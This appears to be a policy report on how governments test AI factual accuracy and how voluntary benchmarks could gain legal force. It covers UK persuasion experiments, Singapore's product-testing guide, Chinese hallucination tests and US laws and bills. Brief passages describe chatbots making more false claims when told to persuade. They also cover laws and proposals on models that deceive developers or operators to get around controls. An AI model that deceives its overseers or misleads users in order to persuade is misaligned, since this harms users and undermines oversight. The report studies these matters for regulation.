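| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Cyber capabilities | None reported |

The entry for GLM-5.3 is based on a description by researchers at Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes CAISI's report as an assessment of the model's cyber capabilities.

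CAISI may still run the narrative test without publishing the results, since the Action Plan calls for publication only "as appropriate." It may also have moved its staff to testing hacking ability, where Chinese models were improving fast. The public has no CAISI score for how often DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5.2 repeats party narratives, and the old scores can't substitute for one. The test had been in use for only a few months, on two changing sets of questions, so it is hardly an established benchmark that a purchasing agency could adopt.

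The newer reports are better in other ways. CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks before it saw DeepSeek V4 Pro's results. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's set, it performed like GPT-5, released eight months earlier. A rule that let suppliers choose their own benchmarks would similarly encourage them to pick ones that flatter their models.

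Even a fixed benchmark can give unstable results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) lists GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write attacks on software. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's own report had put the model at 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The difference is nearly three standard errors, so the testers may have used different settings.

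Some tests still measure knowledge. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 91.4% on a set of difficult science questions, against 95.5% for GPT-5.5. These questions test a kind of factual accuracy, but they are multiple choice and cover only biology, chemistry and physics.

The same report has a separate benchmark of sensitive biological questions, which CAISI says "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". The testers wanted to know whether safeguards would stop the model from replying, so a detailed but completely wrong answer would count as a failure of the safeguards, just as a correct one would. This is sensible because even a reply with mistakes is a warning sign, but it means the result is not evidence of what the model knows.

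For the mathematics questions, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. The prompt includes an instruction to end each answer with a confidence level from 0% to 100%. CAISI could have measured calibration with almost no extra work by comparing these confidence levels with whether each answer was correct, but it reported only the percentage of correct answers.

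## How other governments test factual accuracy

CAISI's narrative test grades a model's answers, but it doesn't show whether people believe them or whether a product built on the model would give the same answers. The UK AI Security Institute has studied how models' answers affect people, and Singapore has written a guide to testing finished products. China's main testing programme, like CAISI, mostly grades models.

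### British experiments on persuasion

Between December 2024 and May 2025, the AI Security Institute and several universities ran three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults each talked about politics with one of 19 language models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments. The journal Science published the paper in December 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025).

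Participants first rated their agreement with statements on a political issue, on a scale of 0 to 100. They then exchanged two to ten messages with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statements again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation. On average, the persuasive conversations moved opinion by about 9 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained for GPT-4o.

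The models made 466,769 checkable claims, far too many for people to check, so a version of GPT-4o with web search rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers counted anything above 50 as accurate. On a sample of claims, the model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That is good agreement, but the model and the fact-checkers could still differ on which claims score above 50.

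By this measure, 81% of the claims were accurate. But accuracy fell when the researchers used the most persuasive of their eight sets of instructions, which told the model to present plenty of high-quality facts and evidence. These are the shares of claims that the grader rated accurate:

| | Told to use facts and evidence | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
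| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The percentages understate the change because the models also made more claims. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. That works out to more than nine inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with roughly two. A purchasing rule based only on the share of accurate claims would miss most of that increase.

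Training had a similar effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and had open models send that reply. This made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 percentage points less accurate. But training the same models to imitate persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without making them noticeably more persuasive.

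It isn't clear that the false claims themselves persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they made more claims, and that inaccurate claims had no additional effect after controlling for the number of claims. The researchers also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. However, this instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the experiment provides little evidence about how persuasive a model that lied freely could be.

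Every model in the fact-check was arguing to win, so the 81% figure doesn't estimate how accurate chatbots are in ordinary use. The models are also old now, but it should still be true that a model's accuracy can change a great deal with the instructions a company gives it.

### Chatbots compared with web search

The institute's other study examined the effects of using a chatbot to look something up. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) first surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election. About 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had used a chatbot for political information relevant to their vote. Among those users, 87% considered the chatbots accurate. Their opinion is weak evidence of accuracy, because people who look up something they don't know usually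 can't tell whether the answer is right.

The researchers then ran a randomised trial with 1,147 people. It went as follows:

1. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a seven-point scale of agreement.
2. They researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine.
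3. They rated all the statements again, so that the topics they had not researched served as a comparison.

A chatbot failed only if its users ended up believing more of the false statements, or fewer of the true ones, than people who had used a search engine. Nobody graded the chatbots' answers, so a falsehood about something the statements didn't cover would have gone unnoticed.

Before the research, participants agreed with the true statements about one point more than with the false ones. Research widened that gap by roughly 0.4 points, and the difference between chatbots and search was only about 0.03 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.13 points in favour of search to 0.19 in favour of chatbots. (The paper reports these effects in the units of its statistical model, and the figures here are approximate conversions.)

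The AI Security Institute's plain-language summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, says that people learned "to almost exactly the same extent" from chatbots and from search. That fairly describes the best estimate, but the interval around it is wide compared with a gain of 0.4 points. Chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. The paper says that the interval encloses the range of differences its researchers had defined in advance as negligible, which strictly means that it also includes some that aren't.

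Chatbot users finished slightly faster, in 18 minutes on average compared with 20 for search engine users. Researching the four topics also moved people towards progressive views on them, by about the same amount in both groups. A tester who looked only at the chatbot users might have blamed this shift on political bias in the chatbots.

A second trial, with 1,711 people, compared ordinary GPT-4o with versions told either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned, although instructions mattered a lot in the persuasion experiments. One likely reason is that the persuasion experiments measured whether people agreed with a political position, while the trials mainly measured whether they believed factual statements. Someone can come to support a policy without changing their mind about any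 of the statements tested. People who are looking up facts may also be harder to persuade than people who have agreed to a debate.

Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few models in one country, none known for strong political bias. Their chatbots mostly lacked web search, and search engines now put AI summaries above their results, so chatbots and search engines have become more alike since the study. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* provides some support from experiments in the United States on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more than people who used Google.

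### Singapore's tests of finished products

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises companies to test the application that customers will use, such as a shop's chatbot, and not just the model inside it. AI Verify Foundation and IMDA ran a trial in which more than 30 companies tested real applications. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) argues that most testing has focused on models, but that how an application is used also matters. In a healthcare application, for example, very little hallucination may be acceptable.

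The resulting guide, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), is voluntary. It defines hallucination and inaccuracy as output that is wrong with respect to universal facts or specific source documents. One of its examples is a chatbot's reply about returning wireless headphones. Here is how a shop could run that test, with some invented mistakes:

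1. Before testing, the shop sets a threshold. It decides that at least 95% of the chatbot's claims must be right.
2. Staff write a question about refunds and the expected answer. Under the shop's policy, a customer can get a refund, has 30 days to return the headphones, pays for shipping, must use the original packaging, gets the full price back, and receives it within 5 to 7 business days. That makes six facts.
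3. Staff put the question to the chatbot. It gives a 14-day limit, leaves out the packaging, and gets the rest right.
4. A person or an AI model splits the reply into separate claims, of which there are five.
5. A grader compares each claim with the expected answer. Four of the five claims are right, so precision is 80%. The reply contains four of the six expected facts, so completeness is 67%.
6. Staff look at which documents the chatbot retrieved. If it found last year's policy, the fault lies in the search or the document collection. If it found the current policy, the model misread it.

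A real test would ask many questions, each more than once. IMDA suggests that a question-answering application may put precision ahead of completeness, because users can ask follow-up questions. That works for the shipping cost, but a customer who has already thrown away the box had no reason to ask about packaging.

When there is no expected answer, IMDA recommends testing whether the response is grounded in the retrieved documents. If the chatbot retrieves last year's policy, an answer of "14 days" can be fully grounded but wrong. IMDA tells companies to keep their documents current, but a grounding score won't show whether they have. For summaries, an application that copies out the whole source gets full marks for grounding and completeness, so IMDA suggests measuring length as well.

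The guide also counts some true answers as failures. If someone asks the shop's chatbot whether parents should be responsible for their children's crimes, it should decline to answer, even if it could answer well. KnowOrNot, a tool from Singapore's government technology agency, tests for a related problem. It removes pieces of information from a chatbot's documents one at a time and checks whether the chatbot still tries to answer the questions that depended on them. Answering correctly from memory would therefore count against a chatbot in this test, but not in an ordinary accuracy test.

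Companies choose their own graders, and some hire outsiders. The financial technology firm Tookitaki had the testing company Resaro check an assistant that summarises alerts about possible money laundering. Resaro used 400 samples, including 100 in Mandarin and 100 with deliberate faults such as missing values. It extracted the facts from each summary and compared amounts, dates and names with the correct ones.

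IMDA calls the threshold a "passing mark" but rejects a single mark for every application, since a mistake in a poem matters less than one in immigration screening. Each organisation sets its own mark, and should do so before testing so that it doesn't adjust the mark to fit the results. It may still lower the mark afterwards if it can justify this, for instance because another safeguard will catch the errors. This is sensible advice for a company that wants to find its own mistakes, but it means customers may be comparing products that "passed" quite different standards.

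IMDA allows for fixed pass marks where the consequences of failure would be severe or where a regulation sets one, and gives 95% accuracy in fraud detection as an example of what a regulation might require. It is also developing benchmarks on Singapore's law and on general facts about the country. These would give companies a common reference point, but using them would be optional.

### CAICT's hallucination tests

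The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, has run a safety benchmark with a Chinese industry alliance since April 2024. Taking part is voluntary, unlike the filing that Chinese law requires for many public AI services. ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, an issue of a newsletter that translates and discusses Chinese writing on AI, found that CAICT was publishing results every quarter and that the May 2025 results covered only hallucination.

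CAICT recognises several kinds of hallucination. In *环球时报研究院邀请多位专家聚焦讨论:人工智能幻觉,怎么破?*, Ma's Global Times account of an expert discussion, CAICT department head Shi Lin describes three of them. In a factual hallucination, a model invents an event or cites knowledge that doesn't exist. In a faithfulness hallucination, it loses track of the context, for example by affirming a view in one answer and denying it in the next. The third kind is a mismatch between media, such as a picture that doesn't fit the text a user asked the model to illustrate.

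CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, explains how to test for factual and faithfulness hallucinations. For factual hallucinations, testers compare the output with authoritative outside sources or a database of standard answers. For faithfulness hallucinations, they check whether the output contradicts the user's input or the earlier conversation, and whether the model understood what the user wanted. A factually correct reply could therefore count as a hallucination if it answered the wrong question.

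CAICT's report puts the hallucination rate above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle images or other media. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* adds that all 15 models in one set of results exceeded 10%, though their rates varied widely. These rates aren't comparable with Artificial Analysis's, which leave out correct answers. It is difficult to say whether 10% is bad without knowing how hard CAICT's questions were. CAICT says that results from different testing bodies are hard to compare because the industry hasn't agreed on methods, datasets or measures.

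CAICT also doesn't say which outside sources it considers authoritative. This hardly matters for a question about the boiling point of a metal. But if the sources include official accounts of Chinese politics, an answer that agrees with them could pass CAICT's test for factual hallucination and score badly on CAISI's test of party narratives.

ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in 2026 CAICT invited companies to register models for testing in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. The newsletter doesn't list every test, but those it mentions cover coding models, AI smartphones and other systems, and none is about hallucination. It also withdraws its earlier suggestion that CAICT's benchmark had shrunk to little more than hallucination, which overlooked a detailed assessment of coding models.

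In its July 2025 assessment, CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated two of them high-risk. But ChinAI reports that CAICT anonymises most of its results, so a buyer may know that a risky model exists without knowing which one it is. Certificates could help, since companies will presumably advertise any they earn. If CAICT keeps withholding the names of models that do poorly, though, buyers won't be able to tell a model that failed from one that never entered.

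### What the international network agreed

The US, British and Singaporean institutes belong to a ten-member network with bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. China is not a member. The network met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a first list of agreed practices and open questions two months later, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). NIST calls the consensus "preliminary" and says CAISI will keep advocating for US interests in the discussions.

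In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed this with a longer practice document that builds on NIST's draft guide, AI 800-2. It is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks and grade the results automatically.

The document advises testers who are comparing models to always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model. They may adapt the prompt to each model if the aim is to find out what each is capable of, because a prompt that suits one model may lead another to perform below its ability. The document also recommends familiar precautions, such as human checks on AI graders, repeated runs and reported uncertainty, as well as full records of what the model and the grader wrote.

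Testers who adjust their prompts should use different questions for the final score. Otherwise they may find a prompt that happens to suit those particular questions. As a starting point, the document suggests using 70% to 80% of a benchmark for adjustments and keeping 20% to 30% for the final test. Holding back so few questions can make the final score much less precise. With the tax agency's 200 questions, a final set of 50 would leave a margin of about ±11 points around a score of 80%, compared with ±5.5 for all 200. The network says the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more. An agency with a small benchmark might do better to choose its prompt in advance and use every question for the final score.

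The document also warns that the way testers combine results from repeated attempts changes what they measure. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt, and testers ask five times. It scores almost 100% if one right answer is enough, but about 33% if all five must be right. The first rule might suit a tool whose users can easily recognise a good answer, but probably not a tax helpline, where callers usually get one answer and can't check it.

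The network left the interpretation of results out of scope. Its members have agreed on much of how to produce a score, but not on whether a score of 80%, for example, is good enough for a helpline, or what a government should do if a system scores lower. The document also doesn't cover how to build a new benchmark, and it leaves open which steps an evaluator should prioritize on a limited budget and whether a cheaper version of a test still counts as good practice.

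More importantly for truthfulness, the document deals largely with capability, meaning what a model can do, and leaves out "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Testing whether a model knows the poverty rate measures capability, while testing whether it will give a false rate when a user would prefer one, as in the MASK benchmark, measures propensity. A duty to be truthful would depend heavily on propensity, so the network's agreement covers only part of what a regulator would need to measure.

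### Testing the model, the product or the effect on users

The designs differ in what they count as a failure, who decides, and what they put to the test:

| | Failure | Grader | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT's hallucination tests | Output that conflicts with authoritative sources, the user's input or the earlier conversation | CAICT | Model |
| The network's practice document | Whatever the chosen benchmark marks wrong | A program or AI model, which people check | Model |
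| Singapore's guide | A claim that the expected answer or source doesn't support, or an answer outside the product's subject | The company's choice of rule, AI model or person | Finished product |
| UK persuasion experiments | A claim that scores 50 or less out of 100 | An AI model, which fact-checkers validated | Model with persuasive instructions, and users' opinions |
| UK search trial | Users who learn less than people using a search engine | No one grades the answers | Effect on users |

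Amsterdam's Dutch benchmark also tests models alone.

A good result on one kind of test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. In the persuasion experiments, new instructions alone made GPT-4o much less accurate, and a company building a sales assistant could write similar ones, which is a strong reason to test the finished product. But a product test can't measure what users end up believing, because some will distrust a correct answer and others will check a wrong one.

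Tests on users come closest to measuring the harm that worries governments, but they are slow and expensive. The British search trial had more than a thousand participants and still couldn't rule out a fairly large difference in how much people learned. Developers had released newer models by the time the paper appeared. A shop can rerun its refund questions whenever it changes its chatbot, but a government could hardly repeat a trial like the British one for every new version of every product.

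## How a voluntary benchmark gains legal force

No benchmark binds a company by itself. It gains legal force when a legislature, regulator or buyer attaches a consequence to the score, or to what a company says about the score. There are six main ways to do this, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Route | Who enforces it | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose results | Usually an attorney general | A fine for not publishing, whatever the score |
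| Liability for false claims about results | A consumer protection agency or attorney general | An order to stop, then fines for breaking the order |
| Legal protection for following a voluntary framework | A court, when a company raises the defence | The company loses the defence |
| Condition of purchase | The buyer | No sale, or loss of the contract |
| Presumption of compliance | A regulator | The company has to prove compliance some other way |
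| Statutory pass mark | The agency that the law names | Nobody may sell, buy or use the product |

The order reflects how much depends on the test itself and how widely the rule applies, not the cost to a company. A company that advertises a false score could easily lose more than one that misses out on a contract.

### Published frameworks and incident reports

A company can satisfy a duty to disclose no matter how bad its result is. If a law required developers to publish their hallucination rates, a developer could comply by publishing a rate of 57% but would break the law by withholding a rate of 4%.

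Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have disclosure laws for developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, describes them as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and requires incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and requires them within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law also takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier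 developers, starting in 2028.

None of the three laws appears to require a model's ordinary answers to be correct. They address catastrophes, so a chatbot that gives thousands of people the wrong tax deadline would not trigger an incident report. An audit would presumably cover factual accuracy only if the developer had included it in its own framework.

California's law comes closest to addressing AI truthfulness in two provisions. The first imposes a duty of honesty on the company by forbidding developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The second requires an incident report when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls and this makes a catastrophe more likely. This provision concerns a form of honesty in the MASK sense, but it covers a model's statements to its developer, not to the public.

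A legislature could easily require developers to include accuracy scores in the documents they have to publish. It would need to name the benchmarks, though, or developers could pick ones on which they score well.

### False claims about accuracy

Ordinary consumer protection law covers a false accuracy figure in an advertisement, so a company can be liable for one without a law specific to AI. Two American cases illustrate this.

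Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. According to the Texas Attorney General's Office, at least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 and, Healthcare Dive reports, a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same number.

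The attorney general, Ken Paxton, found these figures "likely inaccurate" and announced a settlement on 18 September 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). The state relied on a general ban on deceptive acts in trade. Pieces paid nothing, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). The company must explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

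Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The agreement lasts five years, and the company says the attorney general can end it after one. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the rate was accurate.

It would have been a hard question to settle by testing. Suppose the figure means that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contains a severe hallucination. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, the chance of finding no severe hallucinations in n summaries would be

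(1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

This falls to 5% when n is about 300,000, so an auditor would have to check that many summaries and find no severe errors to support the claim with 95% confidence. At five minutes per summary, that would take one person more than twelve years of full-time work. If the auditor found one severe error, the number of summaries needed would rise to about 470,000. The auditor would also need a definition of "severe", which is one reason it is useful to make the company explain its metrics even if nobody repeats the test.

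In the second case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of advertising its AI Content Detector as 98% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. Independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content.

That comparison may be too harsh. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes the 53% as the share of non-academic AI-generated text that the detector classified correctly. It gives no figure for human writing. If the detector never misclassified human writing, it would be right about 76% of the time on an even mix of AI and human texts, compared with 50% for a coin toss, though even that is far below 98%.

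The FTC alleges that the gap arose because the company had trained or fine-tuned the model to classify only academic writing, whereas its customers mostly submitted marketing text. The advertisement would therefore have been misleading even if the detector had scored 98% on academic papers. NIST's statistical report distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy, and a company that reports the first correctly can still break the law by presenting it as the second.

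The FTC approved its final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC’s AI Crackdown Continues*. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them at the time. The company must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. The proposed version was to last 20 years and also required Workado to describe its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The announced terms include no payment for the original advertisement, but each breach of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

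Neither order sets a minimum accuracy or names a benchmark. Pieces could presumably advertise a severe hallucination rate of one in 100, and Workado an accuracy of 53%, if they had the evidence. The companies can choose their own tests and then defend them. This route also applies only when a company makes a claim, so a developer that publishes no accuracy figures has little to fear from it. That could discourage companies from publishing any.

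### Following NIST's framework as a defence

The third route is to reward companies for following voluntary guidance. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, allows the attorney general to seek fines from companies that develop or use AI for prohibited purposes, such as encouraging self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

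Since the profile doesn't set an acceptable rate of confabulation, a company could probably qualify for the defence without showing that its model is accurate. The Texas act contains no general duty to give accurate answers, so the defence rarely concerns truthfulness. It mainly gives companies a legal reason to follow NIST's process.

Because the act refers to the latest version, NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote by the Texas legislature. If the White House had NIST rewrite the profile, as it has with the main framework's references to misinformation, the revision would alter a company's position in a Texas court.

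Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as first passed, offered a similar defence to companies that followed NIST's framework and corrected their own violations. But the legislature postponed it before it took effect, so Texas is the stronger example.

### Cryptography and federal buyers

NIST has far more experience with binding tests in cryptography. Its FIPS 140 standard covers cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. A working group from government and industry developed the first version, which NIST published in 1994, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2019).

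The legal force comes from the U.S. Code, under which the Secretary of Commerce uses NIST's work to prescribe standards for federal information systems and must make minimum information security requirements "compulsory and binding". The rule covers systems that contractors run for an agency, but not national security systems. NIST's *Compliance FAQs* add that agencies can't waive a mandatory standard, although some of NIST's information processing standards aren't mandatory.

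In practice it works like this:

1. A vendor pays an independent laboratory, which a federal programme has accredited, to test its module against the standard.
2. The laboratory sends its results to the validation programme, which serves the US and Canadian governments.
3. The programme reviews the results and issues a numbered certificate.
4. A federal agency that needs encryption checks the certificate before it buys.

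The penalty for failing validation is commercial. NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as "unprotected plaintext", so an agency can't use the module to meet its security obligations. The programme can also revoke a certificate if it confirms that a module doesn't comply. The vendor may still sell to private customers, though many of them follow the federal standards voluntarily. NIST has validated over 5,000 modules since the programme began, and more than 1,000 of them are active.

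The original standard had four security levels, because routine administrative data needs less protection than data on which lives depend. A standard for truthful AI could likewise have different levels for different uses. As in the original programme, private laboratories could do most of the testing, so NIST wouldn't need the staff to test every product itself.

The programme also shows the limits of certifying one component. A vendor can put a validated module in a new product, but NIST gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. That problem would be worse with language models, because a company's instructions can make the same model much less accurate, as instructions did in the British persuasion experiments. A certificate for the model would be little evidence that a chatbot given such instructions is accurate.

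Slow updates are another problem. The second version of the standard dates from 2001, and testing under the third began only in September 2020. NIST reviewed the second version after five years, but there was no consensus to move to a third until an international standard changed in 2012. Cryptographic requirements can stay useful that long, but a factual benchmark can become too easy for leading models in a year or two.

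The same statute might already allow the Commerce Secretary to make an accuracy test compulsory for AI that federal agencies use. It covers standards necessary to improve "the efficiency of operation or security" of federal systems, and a chatbot that gives callers wrong answers is arguably inefficient. This would be a new use of a power that mostly concerns security, and the President could reject or change the standard. The standard would in any case apply only to government systems, not to products for the general public.

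A buyer can also write its own accuracy requirement into a contract without using this statute, as federal agencies have begun to do with language models.

### Face recognition and Virginia's 98% rule

A presumption of compliance applies more widely than a purchasing rule because it can cover a whole market. The law sets a general duty, and a company that follows a recognised technical standard is presumed to have met that duty. European harmonised standards work this way. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then show that it met the duty by other means.

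Virginia has a statutory pass mark for face recognition, based on a voluntary NIST test. Developers choose whether to submit their algorithms, and NIST reports the error rates without declaring that any algorithm has passed. Virginia was the first state to require a NIST evaluation of the face recognition technology that police use, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022).

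The Code of Virginia requires an algorithm to show two things:

- at least 98% true positives on one or more relevant datasets in a NIST report
- "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender.

The first requirement is to pass a test with a numerical threshold and a named tester. The second is more general, and someone has to decide what "minimal" means. The state's purchasing division makes that decision and judges whether algorithms meet both requirements, keeping a list of those that police may use. Vendors have to supply new NIST results every year. A police force can ask the division to review an unlisted algorithm, but it has to meet the same criteria.

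The division's current rule is stricter than the statute. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) says that every approved algorithm reached 98% on at least five datasets in NIST's verification test or at least three in its identification test. Verification checks whether two photographs show the same person, while identification searches a database for one face. An algorithm that reached 98% on one relevant dataset and 90% on the others could satisfy the statute's wording and still not be approved. Officials therefore have considerable control over the pass mark, even though it looks fixed.

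The measure also leaves out false matches, because "true positives" covers only how often the system finds a match that really exists. Verification tests usually deal with this by holding the false match rate low. But the heading of Virginia's list cites identification results at "R=1, T=0", NIST's notation for taking the top candidate with no minimum similarity.

Suppose police run 1,000 searches for people who are in the database, and the right person ranks first in 985. The system scores 98.5% and passes. They then run 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the database. If the system has no minimum similarity threshold, it returns an innocent person every time, and its score is still 98.5%. A factual benchmark has the same flaw if it rewards right answers but doesn't penalize wrong ones. This way of scoring makes some sense for investigators, who are supposed to treat the result as a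 lead, and the directive warns that fair outcomes also depend on trained examiners and sound practice. But a 98% pass mark could easily give an officer or a jury too much confidence in a match.

The directive is more specific about versions. It lists algorithms by number, such as idemia-010 and idemia-011, and tells police to confirm with the vendor that they are using the one that met the threshold. A language model's developer may update it several times a year, and the same name can cover different settings. A rule like Virginia's for language models would have to treat each update as a new product or allow for the possibility that the model in use might differ from the approved one.

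A law that relies on another body's test is at risk if that body stops running it. Virginia's law still cites NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, which NIST renamed in 2023. The name change does no harm, but if NIST stopped testing, police could not obtain the annual results the law requires. A state that had tied a truthfulness rule to CAISI's party-narrative test would already lack results for the newer DeepSeek and GLM models.

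A pass mark is also much easier to set for face recognition than for truthfulness. Whether two photographs show the same person has a factual answer that people of different political views can agree on. The test data can be very large, so chance has little effect on whether an algorithm reaches 98%. On a benchmark of 200 factual questions, a score of 98% has a margin of error of about ±2 points, not counting any disputes over the reference answers.

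### Federal proposals for compulsory testing

No federal law requires AI developers to submit models to the US institute for testing, and the executive order of June 2026 didn't change that. Congress has considered several proposals this year that would go further, and they differ on who should do the testing.

One approach is to give the institute a permanent legal basis while keeping its work voluntary. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the institute in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A Senate bill, S. 3952, would do the same and direct the institute to develop voluntary testing standards. These bills would make it harder for a later administration to abolish the institute, but they wouldn't require any developer to have its models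 tested.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also wrote a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It combined incident reporting and outside verification with a three-year limit on state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July they and four other members introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

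The FRONTIER Act combines several of the routes. Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model's capabilities, intended uses and risks, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. The government would license private organisations to verify developers' work, and civil penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. According to PolicyRisk, the Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. A developer might mention factual accuracy in its report, but the penalties and emergency powers are not aimed at inaccuracy.

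Other proposals would give the government more direct control. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had been negotiating a Senate bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models. Companies could challenge a decision in court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests and had not published any text.

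Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed the plan closest to compulsory government testing. Under the framework she released in October, NIST would set standards for frontier models, and the government and outside groups would test the models continuously, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Independent auditors would then confirm that developers met the standards. A committee aide suggested that national security experts might test whether models help with weapons, while outside testers checked whether AI agents deceive their operators. The framework isn't a bill, and how it would be enforced is undecided, though the aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties.

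| Proposal | Who would test or verify | What the government could do | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3952 | The US institute, voluntarily | Issue voluntary standards | Senate bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations | Fine developers and suspend dangerous models | In House committees |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Under negotiation | Block a model's release | No published text |
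| Cantwell framework | Government and outside groups | Undecided | Principles only |

The November elections improved the prospects for compulsory testing. Democrats won both chambers and take control in January 2027, which puts Cantwell in line to chair the Commerce Committee. Bills that haven't passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse, and their supporters would have to reintroduce them. A new bill would also need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, and the administration has so far preferred voluntary testing.

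Democrats are preparing bills to require independent testing of advanced systems, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The testing will probably concern catastrophic risks, as it does in Cantwell's framework. The agenda also includes consumer protection and may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm. Those parts seem more likely to affect factual accuracy, because a person harmed by a chatbot's wrong advice about a drug dose could have a claim against the company even if its model had passed every federal test.

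## The truthfulness requirement in US federal purchasing

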